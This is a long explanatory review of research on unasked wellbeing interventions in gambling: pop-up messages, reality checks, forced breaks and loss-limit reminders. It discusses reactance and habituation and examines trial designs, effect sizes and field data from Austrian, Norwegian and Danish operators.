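# Unasked wellbeing interventions: evidence from gambling and gaming, and lessons for AI assistants

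## What these interventions are and how their effects are measured

An unasked intervention is a message, interruption or limit that a person did not request and that is meant to protect their wellbeing. Gambling companies use these interventions on slot machines and betting sites, often because a law or industry code requires it. Makers of video games, phone apps and AI assistants have built their own.

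A reality check is a periodic pop-up that tells gamblers how long they have played and how much they have won or lost. *Do Behaviorally Informed Pop-up Messages Curb Problematic Gambling Behavior?* (2023), from the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, describes experiments on this and three other messages. In a typical case, based on details from that paper, a customer of a Danish online casino has been playing for an hour and eight minutes when a box opens over the game. It shows the time since login, the amount staked (70 kroner) and the result so far (a loss of 64 kroner), with two buttons underneath, "Log out" and "Continue". One click on "Continue" returns the customer to the game.

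Wellbeing interventions are offered unasked mostly because few people seek help or use voluntary tools. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) cites a study by Bijker and colleagues which found that only one in five people with gambling problems had sought help, and one in 25 of those at moderate risk. It also describes an analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers in which 1.31% used a voluntary spending limit.

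### Forms and triggers

The reality check is an informative message, which states a fact, here about the player's own session. Other informative messages state facts about the game itself ("You cannot predict anything in a game of chance"). A self-appraisal message is a question, such as "Do you need to think about taking a break?", that leaves the judgement to the player. Normative feedback compares the player with other people, for instance by stating that few customers play more than 1,000 slot games in a row. A limit reminder appears when players near or reach a sum they set before starting. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) treats all of these as pop-up messages if they halt play on the screen until the player dismisses them or they time out.

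A forced break goes further, because the customer can't click to end it. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* describes how Norsk Tipping, a Norwegian gambling operator, stopped every customer for 90 seconds after 60 minutes of continuous play and displayed the length of the session and of the coming break. In personal contact, a casino employee, a caller from the company or a relative raises the matter directly. This seems to be rare in gambling venues. In one set of records that Riley and colleagues review, staff responded appropriately to signs of problem gambling in only 7% of cases.

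Most real interventions mix these forms, which makes it hard to say what worked. For example, any pop-up is also a short pause. Galipeau, Jacques and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions* that in some laboratory trials, a pause alone cut gambling as much as a pause with a message. The Danish authority deliberately made its messages easy to dismiss. If they had been harder to dismiss, nobody could have separated the effect of the information from the effect of the irritation.

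An intervention also needs a trigger. The simplest is elapsed time, and an hour is a common threshold. A site can instead use the number of spins or an amount of money, such as losses reaching 80% of a limit. Detecting a change in behaviour takes more work. One Danish warning went only to casino customers who were in the top 30% for time played and the top half for number of sessions, and whose time or sessions had risen by 70% from the previous week. The authority chose relative criteria to avoid setting an acceptable level of spending. Unlike a slot machine, a friend, a counsellor or an AI assistant can react to something the person says, such as a remark about borrowing money to keep playing.

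The trigger determines who gets the message. A message triggered after an hour of continuous play reaches few gamblers, a problem that Galipeau and colleagues find throughout the literature. They mention a trial in which a 30-minute interval reached more players than a 60-minute one but did not reduce their gambling any more than the longer interval did. Earlier triggers are also likely to produce more false alarms, meaning interventions aimed at people who were not at risk.

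### Why an interruption might work

The main argument rests on what long play does to attention. Some slot players describe a trance they call the zone. Kruger, Dixon and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect*, call it "dark flow": a pleasurable absorption that can lead people to spend more time or money than they planned. They measured it by asking players how well statements such as "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me" described them. Among 110 players recruited at an Ontario casino, those who reported more dark flow tended to have worse gambling problems, even after the researchers controlled for depression, proneness to boredom and everyday inattention. This correlation doesn't show which causes which. Other researchers speak of dissociation, a detachment from time, surroundings and oneself. *The time of your life* explains that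 absorbed people lose track of time because tracking it takes attention, and they have little to spare.

If this is right, a pause gives players a chance to notice the time and their balance again. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* includes Griffiths's recommendation of a break of at least five minutes after each hour on fast, repetitive games. He argued that people struggle to keep to their own limits while playing, and that a break lets them cool off and think.

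In a virtual-reality experiment by Stewart and Wohl, players who dissociated more were worse at keeping to their spending limits, but only when no pop-up reminded them of the limit (described in Harris and Griffiths, *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*, 2016). Outside gambling, the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports that Danish teenagers used social media less when short pauses made them aware of their screen time.

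The results of a more direct test counted against the idea. Blaszczynski and colleagues, whose trial Harris and Griffiths also review, had 141 university students play electronic blackjack with no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. The breaks made no difference to dissociation, but they increased the craving to go on playing, and the longer break increased it more. One older theory predicts this, since it holds that interrupting a driven behaviour creates an unpleasant tension that pushes the person to complete it. The trial does not settle the question, because students at a simulated table are a poor stand-in for regular gamblers and eight minutes may be too short for a craving to fade. It is still a reason not to assume that a break on its own is harmless.

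Another doubt is whether information is what players lack. Gerle, Lundberg and colleagues (2025), in *I want control and I imagine I have it*, interviewed ten Swedes with a history of severe gambling problems, who described gambling as a protective "bubble". The more gambling damaged the rest of their lives, the more they needed to retreat into the bubble. People in that position may already know roughly how much they have lost, in which case a box showing the figure reminds them of what they are playing to forget.

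### Reactance, habituation and not noticing

Reactance is the urge to resist a message because it seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory as a causal chain. People believe they are free to do something, and then a threat, which may be only social pressure, makes that freedom harder to use. The threat arouses reactance, which motivates people to restore the freedom directly, by doing the forbidden thing, or indirectly, by criticizing whoever sent the message or rejecting the advice. According to the theory, the threat weakens persuasion only by arousing reactance.

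Psychologists at first thought that reactance could not be measured directly. Dillard and Shen later showed that it can be measured as a combination of anger and critical thoughts, and many questionnaires now follow them. Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, had viewers rate statements from 1 to 5. "The message tried to make a decision for me" measures perceived threat to freedom. "This message makes me feel irritated" measures anger, and other items cover whether the viewer's thoughts were mostly unfavourable, negative or bad. The reactance score is the average of the anger and negative-thought items, while perceived threat is scored separately as a cause of reactance. A higher reactance score does not necessarily mean that people reject the advice. In this trial, viewers of the sugar videos showed more reactance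 than viewers of a film about earthquakes, but on average they still agreed with the videos' recommendations.

People resist persuasion for reasons other than a threat to their freedom. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, also list reluctance to change and fear of deception. A gambler may well ignore advice to stop because it comes from a casino. Reactance also differs from backfire, which is any increase in the behaviour that a message aims to reduce, whatever the cause.

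People can pay less attention to a message as they see it repeatedly, even if they don't resent it. This is called habituation, and the clearest figures on it come from computer security. In one study that *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* reviews, the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. People can also pay less attention to a new warning if it looks like familiar ones, according to *When information security depends on font size*. A box that opens in the same format every hour may therefore lose people's attention.

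Many people never take the message in. The German gamblers in the focus groups of *'Out of sight, out of mind'* only vaguely remembered the protection measures on offer, which they found small and easy to miss. Sales data alone can't show whether people missed a message or read it and ignored it, so researchers have to ask them what they saw and how they felt about it. The Danish authority could not do this on live gambling sites, and so could not rule out inattention as the reason for its results. A bigger and more insistent message is harder to miss but more likely to feel like pressure, and repeating it leads to habituation.

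### A ladder of outcomes

Trials differ a good deal in what they count as success. The outcomes form a rough ladder:

1. recalling the message
2. intending to gamble less
3. stopping the current session
4. spending less over the following weeks
5. suffering less harm, such as debt, family conflict or distress

Outcomes on the lower rungs are easier to measure, and much of the evidence is about them. Of the 18 papers that Bjørseth and colleagues pooled, only two followed participants beyond the session, for one and two weeks. Researchers have not agreed on which outcome to use. In *Testing Safer Gambling Video Advertising*, Campbell, Mawby and colleagues measured behaviour, attitudes and intentions together, partly to find out.

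The fact that people remember a message is not evidence that it influenced them. *Eye tracking applied to tobacco smoking* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of warning labels. Labels that urged people to cut down or quit drew attention well, but their effect weakened over the steps between attention and behaviour.

Intentions also only partly predict behaviour. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) combined 92 studies of exercise and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and doing it, which means that intentions account for about 17% of the variation in behaviour. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* reports that, in experiments, medium-to-large changes in intention come with only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. In a study by Riley and colleagues in gambling venues, gamblers who received a brief intervention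 to help them keep to a spending limit intended to spend less over the next 30 days, while a comparison group did not. A month later, both groups had exceeded their limits.

Whether a player ends a session is a poor measure of how much they play that week, since they can log in again later or open an account elsewhere. In another study that Riley and colleagues review, casino customers under exclusion orders often kept gambling in neighbouring jurisdictions, which would not appear in one company's records.

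Gambling spending can be measured as turnover or theoretical loss. Turnover is the total amount a gambler stakes, including winnings staked again, so 100 kroner of deposits can produce several hundred kroner of turnover. Theoretical loss is the total of each stake multiplied by the share the house keeps on average. Staking 1,000 kroner on games with a 5% house share gives a theoretical loss of 50 kroner, regardless of how much the player actually won or lost.

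Spending is also an imperfect measure of harm. The Danish authority treats turnover as the most direct measure of harm in its data, but concedes that the top quarter of spenders will include wealthy people with no problem and leave out poorer people who are in trouble. The usual screening questionnaire, the nine-item Problem Gambling Severity Index, would be a better measure, but gambling companies do not routinely give it to their customers. Average spending can also mislead, because if only people without problems cut back, the average falls but harm does not change. Galipeau and colleagues note that harm can continue after a person stops gambling. Some researchers do measure harm directly. In *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) made short-term harm an outcome of a randomised experiment on people who opted out of gambling companies' marketing.

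### Comparisons, effect sizes and uncertainty

In the analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers, heavy players who set a voluntary limit reduced their spending more than players who set none. The limit may have caused this, or the people who set limits may have already decided to cut down. Random assignment removes this ambiguity because chance alone decides who gets the intervention. The Danish casino, for example, randomly assigned its customers to receive one of three messages or no message. An experiment like this, done with real customers during ordinary use, is called a field experiment. Random assignment works equally well in a laboratory, but Galipeau and colleagues warn that participants there may guess what the researchers hope to see and act accordingly, and that they seldom risk their own money.

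When people are not randomly assigned to an intervention, researchers can use a matched comparison, which pairs each person who received it with a similar person who did not. Auer and colleagues, for example, compared 7,190 Norwegian players who had a forced 90-second break after an hour of play with similar players who had stopped shortly before the hour. The players who had the break spent more over the next 24 hours. But *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* points out that none of the matched players had played past the hour. The break may have caused the extra spending, or people who play longer may simply spend more.

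The standardised effect size g expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individuals vary, and corrects slightly for small samples. If individual stakes have a standard deviation of 100 kroner and the group that saw a message stakes 50 kroner less on average, g is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. This common scale lets researchers pool trials that counted spins with trials that counted money. Bjørseth and colleagues estimate the effect of pop-ups on behaviour at about 0.5. However, g does not show what kind of outcome was measured, and reducing spins by half a standard deviation in one laboratory session matters much less than the same reduction in a year's losses.

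A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true effect. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true value. The interval for the pooled effect just mentioned runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.75, so the average effect in those trials is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain. If a message's interval ran from −0.1 to 0.3, it would include zero, so the message might have had no effect. Many studies also report a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the intervention had no effect. They call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A small trial can easily fall short of statistical significance even when the message works.

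## Laboratory trials of pop-up messages

Single trials are small, so the best starting point is the meta-analysis by Bjørseth and colleagues, which combines 18 papers on studies from 2006 to 2019. On average, pop-up messages had a medium effect on gambling behaviour (g of about 0.5) and a slightly smaller one on cognition (about 0.4), which here covers what players remember, believe and feel. Fourteen of the papers report only laboratory experiments, and seven used university students. Only two studied people gambling with their own money in the place where they normally would.

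### What the average contains

The behavioural figure combines the number of spins, stake size, betting speed, whether players kept to a limit and whether they ended the session. For one study it also includes skin conductance, a sign of arousal. The cognitive figure combines recall of the message with false beliefs about the odds, dissociation, craving and enjoyment. When a study had several measures of one kind, Bjørseth and colleagues averaged them. The pooled 0.5 therefore doesn't describe any single gambling behaviour and can't be converted into money saved. A message that slowed betting without changing the total staked would still raise the average.

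The studies also differed in what they compared pop-ups with. Nine used a control group that saw no pop-up. Seven used another pop-up, such as a box reading "Press OK to continue", and two compared play before and after the message. Comparing a message with a neutral box separates the effect of its words from the effect of the interruption, which a comparison with no pop-up can't do.

The words in a pop-up message may add little to the effect of a pause. *The Interaction of Gambling Outcome and Gambling Harm-Minimisation Strategies for Electronic Gambling*, by Harris and Parke, describes one of the trials in which a pause alone did as much as a message. In this experiment, by Ladouceur and Sévigny, video lottery players who had either forced pauses or messages correcting false beliefs about winning played fewer games than players who had neither. Cloutier and colleagues later found that corrective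 messages reduced false beliefs more than pauses did, but the two groups gambled about the same amount.

The results in the meta-analysis vary far more than chance would produce. An estimated 82% of the variation in the behaviour results, and 73% in the cognition results, reflects real differences between studies (I²). Five studies found effects (g) above 1. Bjørseth and colleagues noticed that the messages in these studies referred to the player's own gambling ("You have reached your preset limit"), while messages with no effect tended to be general statements about the game. They noticed this pattern afterwards and did not test it. A large g can also mean a small absolute change. In one of the five studies, conducted on a live site, the share of sessions that ended after 1,000 slot games rose from about 0.1% to about 1%.

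Bjørseth and colleagues tested whether laboratory studies gave larger effects than studies in natural settings, and found no difference. But only four of the 21 comparisons came from natural settings, too few to reveal much. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority later found that none of its messages significantly reduced turnover on live sites.

The average may also be inflated because studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. Bjørseth and colleagues checked for this, but the missing studies seemed to be ones with large effects, and filling them in statistically raised the behavioural effect to about 0.6. This is weak reassurance, because the method works poorly when studies differ as much as these do. The researchers also calculated that 12 undiscovered studies with no effect would lower the average to 0.2.

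Galipeau and colleagues calculate that a two-group trial needs 128 participants in total for an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.5, and 788 for an effect size of 0.2. Most of the trials described below had fewer than 100. Significant effects found in trials that small tend to be overestimates, because only a large difference can reach significance in a small sample.

### Asking questions and stating losses

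Many early messages tried to correct false beliefs about the odds. Steenbergh and colleagues tested such warnings in an electronic roulette experiment, which Harris and Parke review. The warnings reduced false beliefs, but people gambled just as much money. The psychologists Monaghan and Blaszczynski concluded from results like this that teaching players about probability does not change how they gamble. They proposed self-appraisal messages instead, because they thought people would find a question about their own time and money more relevant than a fact about the machine.

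Among 92 students playing a simulated gambling machine, 83% could recall a pop-up's content without prompting, compared with 15.6% for a static message. Two later experiments by the same researchers tested wording, one with 127 students in a laboratory and one with 124 regular gamblers in a natural setting. Some participants saw informative messages, others saw self-appraisal messages such as "Do you know how long you have been playing?" and "Do you need to think about a break?", and a control group saw neither. Participants reported that the self-appraisal messages had more influence on their thoughts, behaviour and awareness of time than the alternatives did.

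These results, the most cited in favour of self-appraisal wording, rest on self-reports. Someone who has just answered questions about a warning can easily guess that "it influenced me" is the welcome reply. Bjørseth and colleagues set out to exclude self-reported behaviour from their meta-analysis, yet they list one such measure, the likelihood of taking a break, among the behavioural outcomes of the experiment with regular gamblers. The experiments are better evidence that people notice and remember self-appraisal questions than that they gamble less after reading them.

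In *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure*, McGivern, Hussain and colleagues (2019) measured bets directly, although the money was not real. They gave 45 students £1,000 of credit in a simulated roulette game and rigged the results so that everyone lost. For most of the game, students could bet only £50 at a time. At four points, as their losses grew, a message appeared and the student could place one "open" bet of up to £100.

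The messages differed between three randomly assigned groups. One group read how much of the original £1,000 they had spent, another read that gambling is financially risky, and the control group read only "Press OK to Continue". Over the four open bets, the students who saw their own spending staked £150 on average, compared with £235 for those who saw the general warning and £306 for the control group. The students who saw their own spending staked significantly less than either of the other groups. The difference between the general warning and control groups was not significant, though with so few students the trial could easily have missed a real difference of £70.

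This effect is large, but McGivern and colleagues measured only the bet that immediately followed each message, and the game continued until the credit was nearly gone. The trial therefore can't show whether the message would have led anyone to stop, or whether participants would have made up for a cautious bet with larger ones later.

A 2025 preprint, *Information is not enough*, found that a similar message did not change how many bets gamblers placed. Forty gamblers played a virtual slot machine online with money the researchers provided, and pop-ups showed them what percentage of it they had lost. Players with some symptoms of a gambling disorder reacted no differently from players with none.

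The two results are compatible, because a player can make a smaller bet after bad news and still keep playing. The preprint concludes that policies must limit gamblers' losses, since information does not stop people gambling. Its data can't establish this, because the experiment did not test loss limits and 40 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the messages. The experiment is still evidence against assuming that a personal figure is enough to make a warning work.

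### Warning people while they win or lose

A message's effect may also depend on whether the gambler is winning or losing. Ginley, Whelan and colleagues (2016), in *Gambling warning messages*, randomly assigned students to mostly win or mostly lose at a slot machine, and to see periodic warnings or none. Bjørseth and colleagues report that 154 students took part.

Students who saw warnings while winning made the fewest spins of the four groups and sped up the least over the session. Students who saw warnings while losing kept spinning as much and as fast as before, but they reduced their bets compared with the students who saw warnings while winning. This difference in bet size is hard to interpret because both groups saw warnings, and it could come partly from losing itself, which leaves people with less to stake.

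Harris and Parke had found almost the reverse. They recruited 30 people who had recently played gambling machines and had each of them bet counters on a computerised coin toss in two sessions, days apart. Without telling the players, they set one session to produce wins 75% of the time and the other to produce losses 75% of the time. After the sixteenth round, players saw a full-screen message for 15 seconds, with an instruction to pause and a question about whether they were in control of their risk-taking.

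After the message, players in the losing session slowed from 2.99 to 2.58 bets a minute, while their speed in the winning session did not change significantly. But their stakes rose in both sessions. In the losing session, the average stake rose from 22 counters a round to 47, so players staked 121 counters a minute, up from 68, even though they were betting more slowly.

Stakes had been climbing steadily before the message appeared, and no group played on without a message, so the later rise may simply have continued that trend. It would therefore be wrong to call it a backfire. Without a comparison group, the slower betting can't be confidently credited to the message either. Harris and Griffiths add that players were risking tokens, which probably dulled their reactions to both the losses and the warning.

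Ginley and colleagues' design is stronger because it included players who saw no warnings. If their result holds, it is a problem for systems that send a message when losses mount, because warnings at that stage did not reduce the number of spins in this experiment. The warning may have persuaded only winning players because they could leave with a profit, whereas losing players who stopped had to accept the loss. The experiment did not test this explanation.

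The two studies conflict, and the result of each also depends on the measure used. On betting speed, messages appeared to help losing players in Harris and Parke's study but not in Ginley and colleagues' study. On bet size, they appeared to help only in Ginley and colleagues' study.

### Reminding people of their own limit

The most favourable laboratory results come from reminders of a limit that the player set in advance. In the virtual-reality experiment by Stewart and Wohl, 59 students chose a spending limit and then played a slot machine. Those who saw a pop-up when they reached their limit were significantly more likely to keep to it than those who did not. The pop-up did not increase their craving to continue, unlike the longer breaks in the blackjack trial by Blaszczynski and colleagues.

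Wohl and colleagues tested pop-up reminders again with 72 players and added an animated educational video. Auer and Griffiths (2015) explain in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* that all the players set a limit and half received a pop-up when they reached it. The reminder also helped these players keep to their limit.

A reminder at the limit comes after the player has already spent the money. *A limit approaching pop-up message reduces gambling expenditures* (Tabri, Hollingshead and Wohl, 2019) therefore tested an earlier one. Eighty-eight gamblers from the community, with an average age of 55, received money to play a slot machine in a virtual casino. One group saw a reminder as they approached their limit and a second when they reached it, while the comparison group saw only the reminder at the limit. The early reminder reduced spending, and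 more players stopped before they reached the limit.

The pop-up message did not help players with what Tabri and colleagues call a financially focused self-concept, meaning that money is central to how they see themselves. People who gamble mainly to make money have a reason to treat a limit as an obstacle, and a reminder that they have little money left may make them think about how little time they have to win back their losses.

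Three of the five studies in the meta-analysis with effects above 1 tested limit reminders. One likely reason is that players chose the limit themselves, so a reminder should arouse less reactance than a message imposing someone else's goal. A less encouraging reason is that participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped for, since the researchers told them they had reached their limit and then counted how many stopped. The money had also come from the researchers, which makes stopping easier than it would be for someone trying to win back the rent.

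Not every trial of this kind succeeded. Riley and colleagues cite an experiment by Hollingshead and colleagues in which personalised feedback on their play did not help people using a virtual machine at a gambling venue keep to a limit. Even a reliable reminder would help only people who have set a limit, and few online gamblers set one voluntarily.

### Gamblers using their own money

Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions*, tried to remove the main weakness of these experiments by inviting French online gamblers to a hospital laboratory in Nantes to play on their favourite site, with their own accounts and money. Participants could play for up to three hours and stop whenever they liked. The researchers watched each screen remotely and triggered four pop-ups between bets, spaced according to how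 long the person usually played. Each pop-up stayed until the player closed it.

One group saw informative messages, such as "Play only with the money you can lose". A second group saw self-appraisal questions, two of them nearly identical to those of Monaghan and Blaszczynski. The control group saw blank boxes. The researchers had planned for 103 participants but analysed 58, all of whom played poker or bet on sports or horses. For ethical reasons, the protocol required the researchers to refund any losses above a participant's usual level. They did not tell participants this, and nobody needed a refund.

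Neither kind of message changed behaviour during the session by a statistically significant amount:

| Group | People | Average staked | Average time played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank pop-ups | 23 | €13.15 | 59 minutes |
| Informative messages | 16 | €5.19 | 39 minutes |
| Self-appraisal messages | 19 | €21.45 | 47 minutes |

The group that saw self-appraisal questions staked the most, the opposite of what Caillon and colleagues had predicted. Stakes varied so widely between individuals that this may be chance. An overall test found a significant difference in stakes among the three groups, but neither group that saw a message differed significantly from the group that saw a blank box.

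Fifteen days later, the researchers checked the participants' gambling accounts and again found no difference in money staked. Sports and horse bettors who had seen the self-appraisal questions spent less time gambling than those who had seen blank boxes, but they had also come to expect more from gambling. At-risk gamblers who had seen informative messages were less inclined to believe that they could control the outcome of a game. With so many outcomes and subgroups, some differences will appear by chance, so these findings need repeating before anyone relies on them.

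As in earlier work, people remembered questions better than facts. In the self-appraisal group, 77% correctly recalled one message, compared with 35% in the informative group. Most people in both groups could not recall a second message, although they kept each one open for about eight seconds. The self-appraisal group's better recall did not lead to lower stakes.

Caillon and colleagues also asked people what they thought of the pop-ups. Of those who saw messages, 83% said the pop-ups had little or no influence on how they gambled, and 54% felt disturbed by them. Among at-risk gamblers, 94% reported little or no influence and 69% felt disturbed. Some called the pop-ups irritating and compared them to advertisements. Yet 65% of the at-risk gamblers and 80% of the others thought such messages could be useful for protecting players.

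The trial is serious but limited evidence against the claim that self-appraisal wording reduces gambling. With groups of 16 to 23 people, it could reliably detect only a very large effect. The control group's play was also interrupted four times, so the trial tested whether the wording adds anything to the interruption, not whether interruptions themselves reduce gambling.

### A replica bar in Quebec

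Galipeau and colleagues argue that when researchers provide the stake in a laboratory trial, participants can't lose money they can't afford, so the experiment has a built-in spending limit. Better measurement, they say, can't fix this. Prizes are also small. One trial offered a chance to win a 19-inch television.

Trials in real venues have other problems. When Gainsbury and colleagues tested messages on machines in working venues, one owner asked them to replace four 15-second messages an hour with a single 10-second message. Researchers who depend on a company for access may also hesitate to publish results it dislikes.

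The Quebec team therefore built a bar in a university laboratory, with dim lighting, music, a researcher posing as the bartender, and the same model of gambling machine used in the province. They set out to recruit 80 people who regularly play such machines, and told them the study was about how realistic the bar felt. Participants bring their own cash and believe that any losses are real. They can take breaks, buy snacks and, if they ask, withdraw more money from their bank account. A hidden camera records what they do. After two hours at most, the researchers reveal the deception, return any money lost and pay out winnings of up to 500 Canadian dollars.

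Half of the participants see prevention messages, the first after 10 minutes and the rest at half-hour intervals. Each message fills the screen for 15 seconds. It gives the time played, warns of serious losses, asks a self-appraisal question and suggests that a break could help. The question changes each time so that players are less likely to get used to it. The other half play without the messages. As a standard feature, all the machines require players to choose a new time limit when the old one runs out, so the trial measures what the messages add to an existing safeguard.

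In *Warning messages for electronic gambling machines*, Ginley, Whelan and colleagues (2017) concluded from earlier research that messages work best when they interrupt play and the player has to remove them. The Quebec machines can't do either properly, because the message closes by itself and the buttons and music keep working behind it.

The researchers record the money inserted, the speed of betting, the length of the session and any breaks. Afterwards they measure reactance. They also ask whether participants believed their own money was at stake, because the trial loses its main advantage if people saw through the deception.

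Galipeau and colleagues chose their sample size by assuming that the messages would have an effect of about 0.6, close to the adjusted figures in the meta-analysis. Even if the effect is that large, the trial has only a 72% to 78% chance of detecting it. If the true effect is 0.3, a trial would need about 350 people, so a null result from 80 people would not show that the messages are useless. The ethics committee also required the team to exclude people who probably have a severe gambling problem. Caillon and colleagues and McGivern and colleagues excluded the same group, so these trials provide no direct evidence about the people most in need of help.

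The Quebec team finished recruiting in December 2024 and expected to publish in 2026. No results had appeared by early December of that year.

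## Messages triggered by 1,000 spins or an approaching loss limit

Online gambling sites log every stake, so researchers with access to the logs can see how people playing with their own money respond to a message. An early study of this kind used data from win2day, an Austrian site owned by the national lottery company and Casinos Austria. In 2011, the site began interrupting people who had played 1,000 slot games in a row without logging out or closing the browser. At three to four seconds a game, that takes about an hour. The site counted games instead of time because that was technically easier.

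The pop-up filled about an eighth of the screen and read, "You have now played 1,000 slot games. Do you want to continue?" Clicking "Yes" removed the box, and clicking "No" closed the game.

Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014), in *Is "pop-up" messaging in online slot machine gambling effective*, compared 400,000 randomly chosen sessions from before the message was introduced with 400,000 from after. About 1% of sessions in each sample reached 1,000 games. The number of these that ended at exactly the thousandth game rose from 5 of 4,220 before the message to 45 of 4,205 after it.

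### Nine times as many, and 99% continued

The share of long sessions that ended at game 1,000 rose from 0.12% to 1.07%. This is a ninefold increase in relative terms, or 0.95 percentage points in absolute terms. The site had to show the message about 105 times to end one extra session at that point, and almost 99% of the people who saw it carried on.

Both figures are correct, but they leave very different impressions. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* gives the example of a drug that "cuts risk by half", which sounds more dramatic than one that cuts it by a percentage point, although both descriptions could fit the same drug. According to *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, both health professionals and laypeople judge treatment effects to be larger and more convincing when they are stated in relative terms.

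The ninefold figure also depends on how narrowly the researchers defined the outcome. Very few sessions end at any particular game, because a player can stop after any of them. Between games 990 and 1,010, the two periods differed only at game 1,000. If about five sessions ended at each of the other games in that range, the totals would be 105 without the message and 145 with it, an increase of 38%. The 40 extra sessions are a better measure because that number stays the same however wide the range is.

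The message very probably caused those 40 sessions to end. If new customers or new games had changed how long people played, the number of sessions ending at game 995 or 1,005 would have changed too. Auer and colleagues ran no significance test because they considered the sample too large. That is not a good reason, but a standard test on their counts shows a difference far too big to be chance.

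It is much less clear how much gambling the message prevented. Someone who clicked "No" might have stopped 20 games later anyway, and the researchers had no player data showing who came back.

### A longer message

The site replaced the plain question in September 2013. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* describes the new text, which Auer and Griffiths wrote themselves. It stated the number of games and then added three things:

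- normative feedback: "Only a few people play more than 1,000 slot games"
- a correction of a false belief: "The chance of winning does not increase with the duration of the session"
- advice: "Taking a break often helps", with a reminder that players could choose how long the break lasted

Despite the paper's title, the new text contained no questions about players' own gambling, so the study did not test the self-appraisal questions used in the laboratory. The researchers compared 800,000 sessions from the three months before the change with 800,000 from the three months after. The table shows the results of both studies.

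| Message | Sessions that reached 1,000 games | Ended at game 1,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: none | 4,220 | 5 | 0.12% |
| First study: plain question | 4,205 | 45 | 1.07% |
| Follow-up: plain question | 11,232 | 75 | 0.67% |
| Follow-up: longer message | 11,878 | 169 | 1.42% |

(The follow-up paper gives the last share as 1.39%, but its own counts make it 1.42%.)

The longer message roughly doubled the share of sessions that ended, ending about one extra session for every 130 messages. Auer and Griffiths converted this into a standardised effect size of 0.42, which is usually called small to medium and is close to the average of 0.5 in Bjørseth and colleagues' meta-analysis. Even with an effect of this size, more than 98% of people clicked past the message.

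Most players who ended a session at a message played past the same message on at least one other occasion. This was true of 59 of the 71 players who stopped at the plain question and 98 of the 139 who stopped at the longer message.

The follow-up can't show which changes to the message mattered, because the site made them all at once. The normative sentence might account for the whole difference, or the advice about breaks might have helped while another sentence put people off. Auer and Griffiths acknowledge this, and add that the message may have worked better simply because it was longer.

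The new message may also have worked better because it was unfamiliar. Regular customers had been seeing the same question for about two years, long enough to start dismissing it without reading it. The table gives this explanation some support. The plain question ended 1.07% of long sessions in the first study but only 0.67% in the follow-up, although its wording had not changed. Habituation could explain the fall, as could a change in the site's customers. Either way, the fall of 0.4 percentage points is more than half of the 0.75-point difference that the researchers attribute to the new wording.

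Separating the effects of the three additions would require randomly assigning players to eight versions of the message, one for each combination. *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers* (Auer and Griffiths, 2016) reports a similar experiment by the same researchers with customers of Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. They randomly assigned people to different combinations of three elements: their own losses over six months, a comparison with the average customer, and a recommendation to use the site's safety tools. Showing people the comparison as well as their own figures made no significant difference to how much they gambled over the following week.

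This is some evidence against the idea that the normative sentence produced the effect in Austria, though the two messages were quite different, since one told people about a single long session and the other about months of losses. The experiment also lost much of the benefit of random assignment, because only 5,528 of the 17,452 selected customers took part. Those who received messages had to click "Next" to join, but the control group did not.

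### Reminders at 80% of a loss limit

In Stewart and Wohl's laboratory experiment, 90% of students who saw a reminder of their own limit kept to it, compared with 43% of the others, according to Harris and Griffiths.

Since 2016, nobody has been able to lose more than 20,000 kroner (about €2,100) a month with Norsk Tipping, and anyone who wants to play its riskier games online must also choose a personal monthly limit. When players have used 80% of their personal limit, the company sends them a message with a link to their remaining budget.

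*The effect of loss-limit reminders on gambling behavior* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2018) studied 54,002 customers with a personal limit, 7,884 of whom received at least one reminder between January and March 2017. The researchers tried to match each reminded player with customers who had received no reminder, were of the same sex and age group, played the same types of game, and had stakes and theoretical losses within 10% of the reminded player's. They found matches for 4,692 of the reminded players, with an average of 17 matches each. They compared each player's gambling from May to July with the first three months of the year. The study covers a far longer period than the 1,000-game studies, and it measures money instead of whether a session ended.

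Both groups gambled more on average. Theoretical loss rose by about 10% among reminded players and about 55% among their matches, while the amount staked rose by 9% and 38%, respectively. The argument for the reminder is that spending grew more slowly among the players who received it.

For their main statistical test, the researchers instead checked whether each reminded player's theoretical loss had grown less than the average for that player's matched players. It had in 64% of cases, which they compared with the 50% expected by chance.

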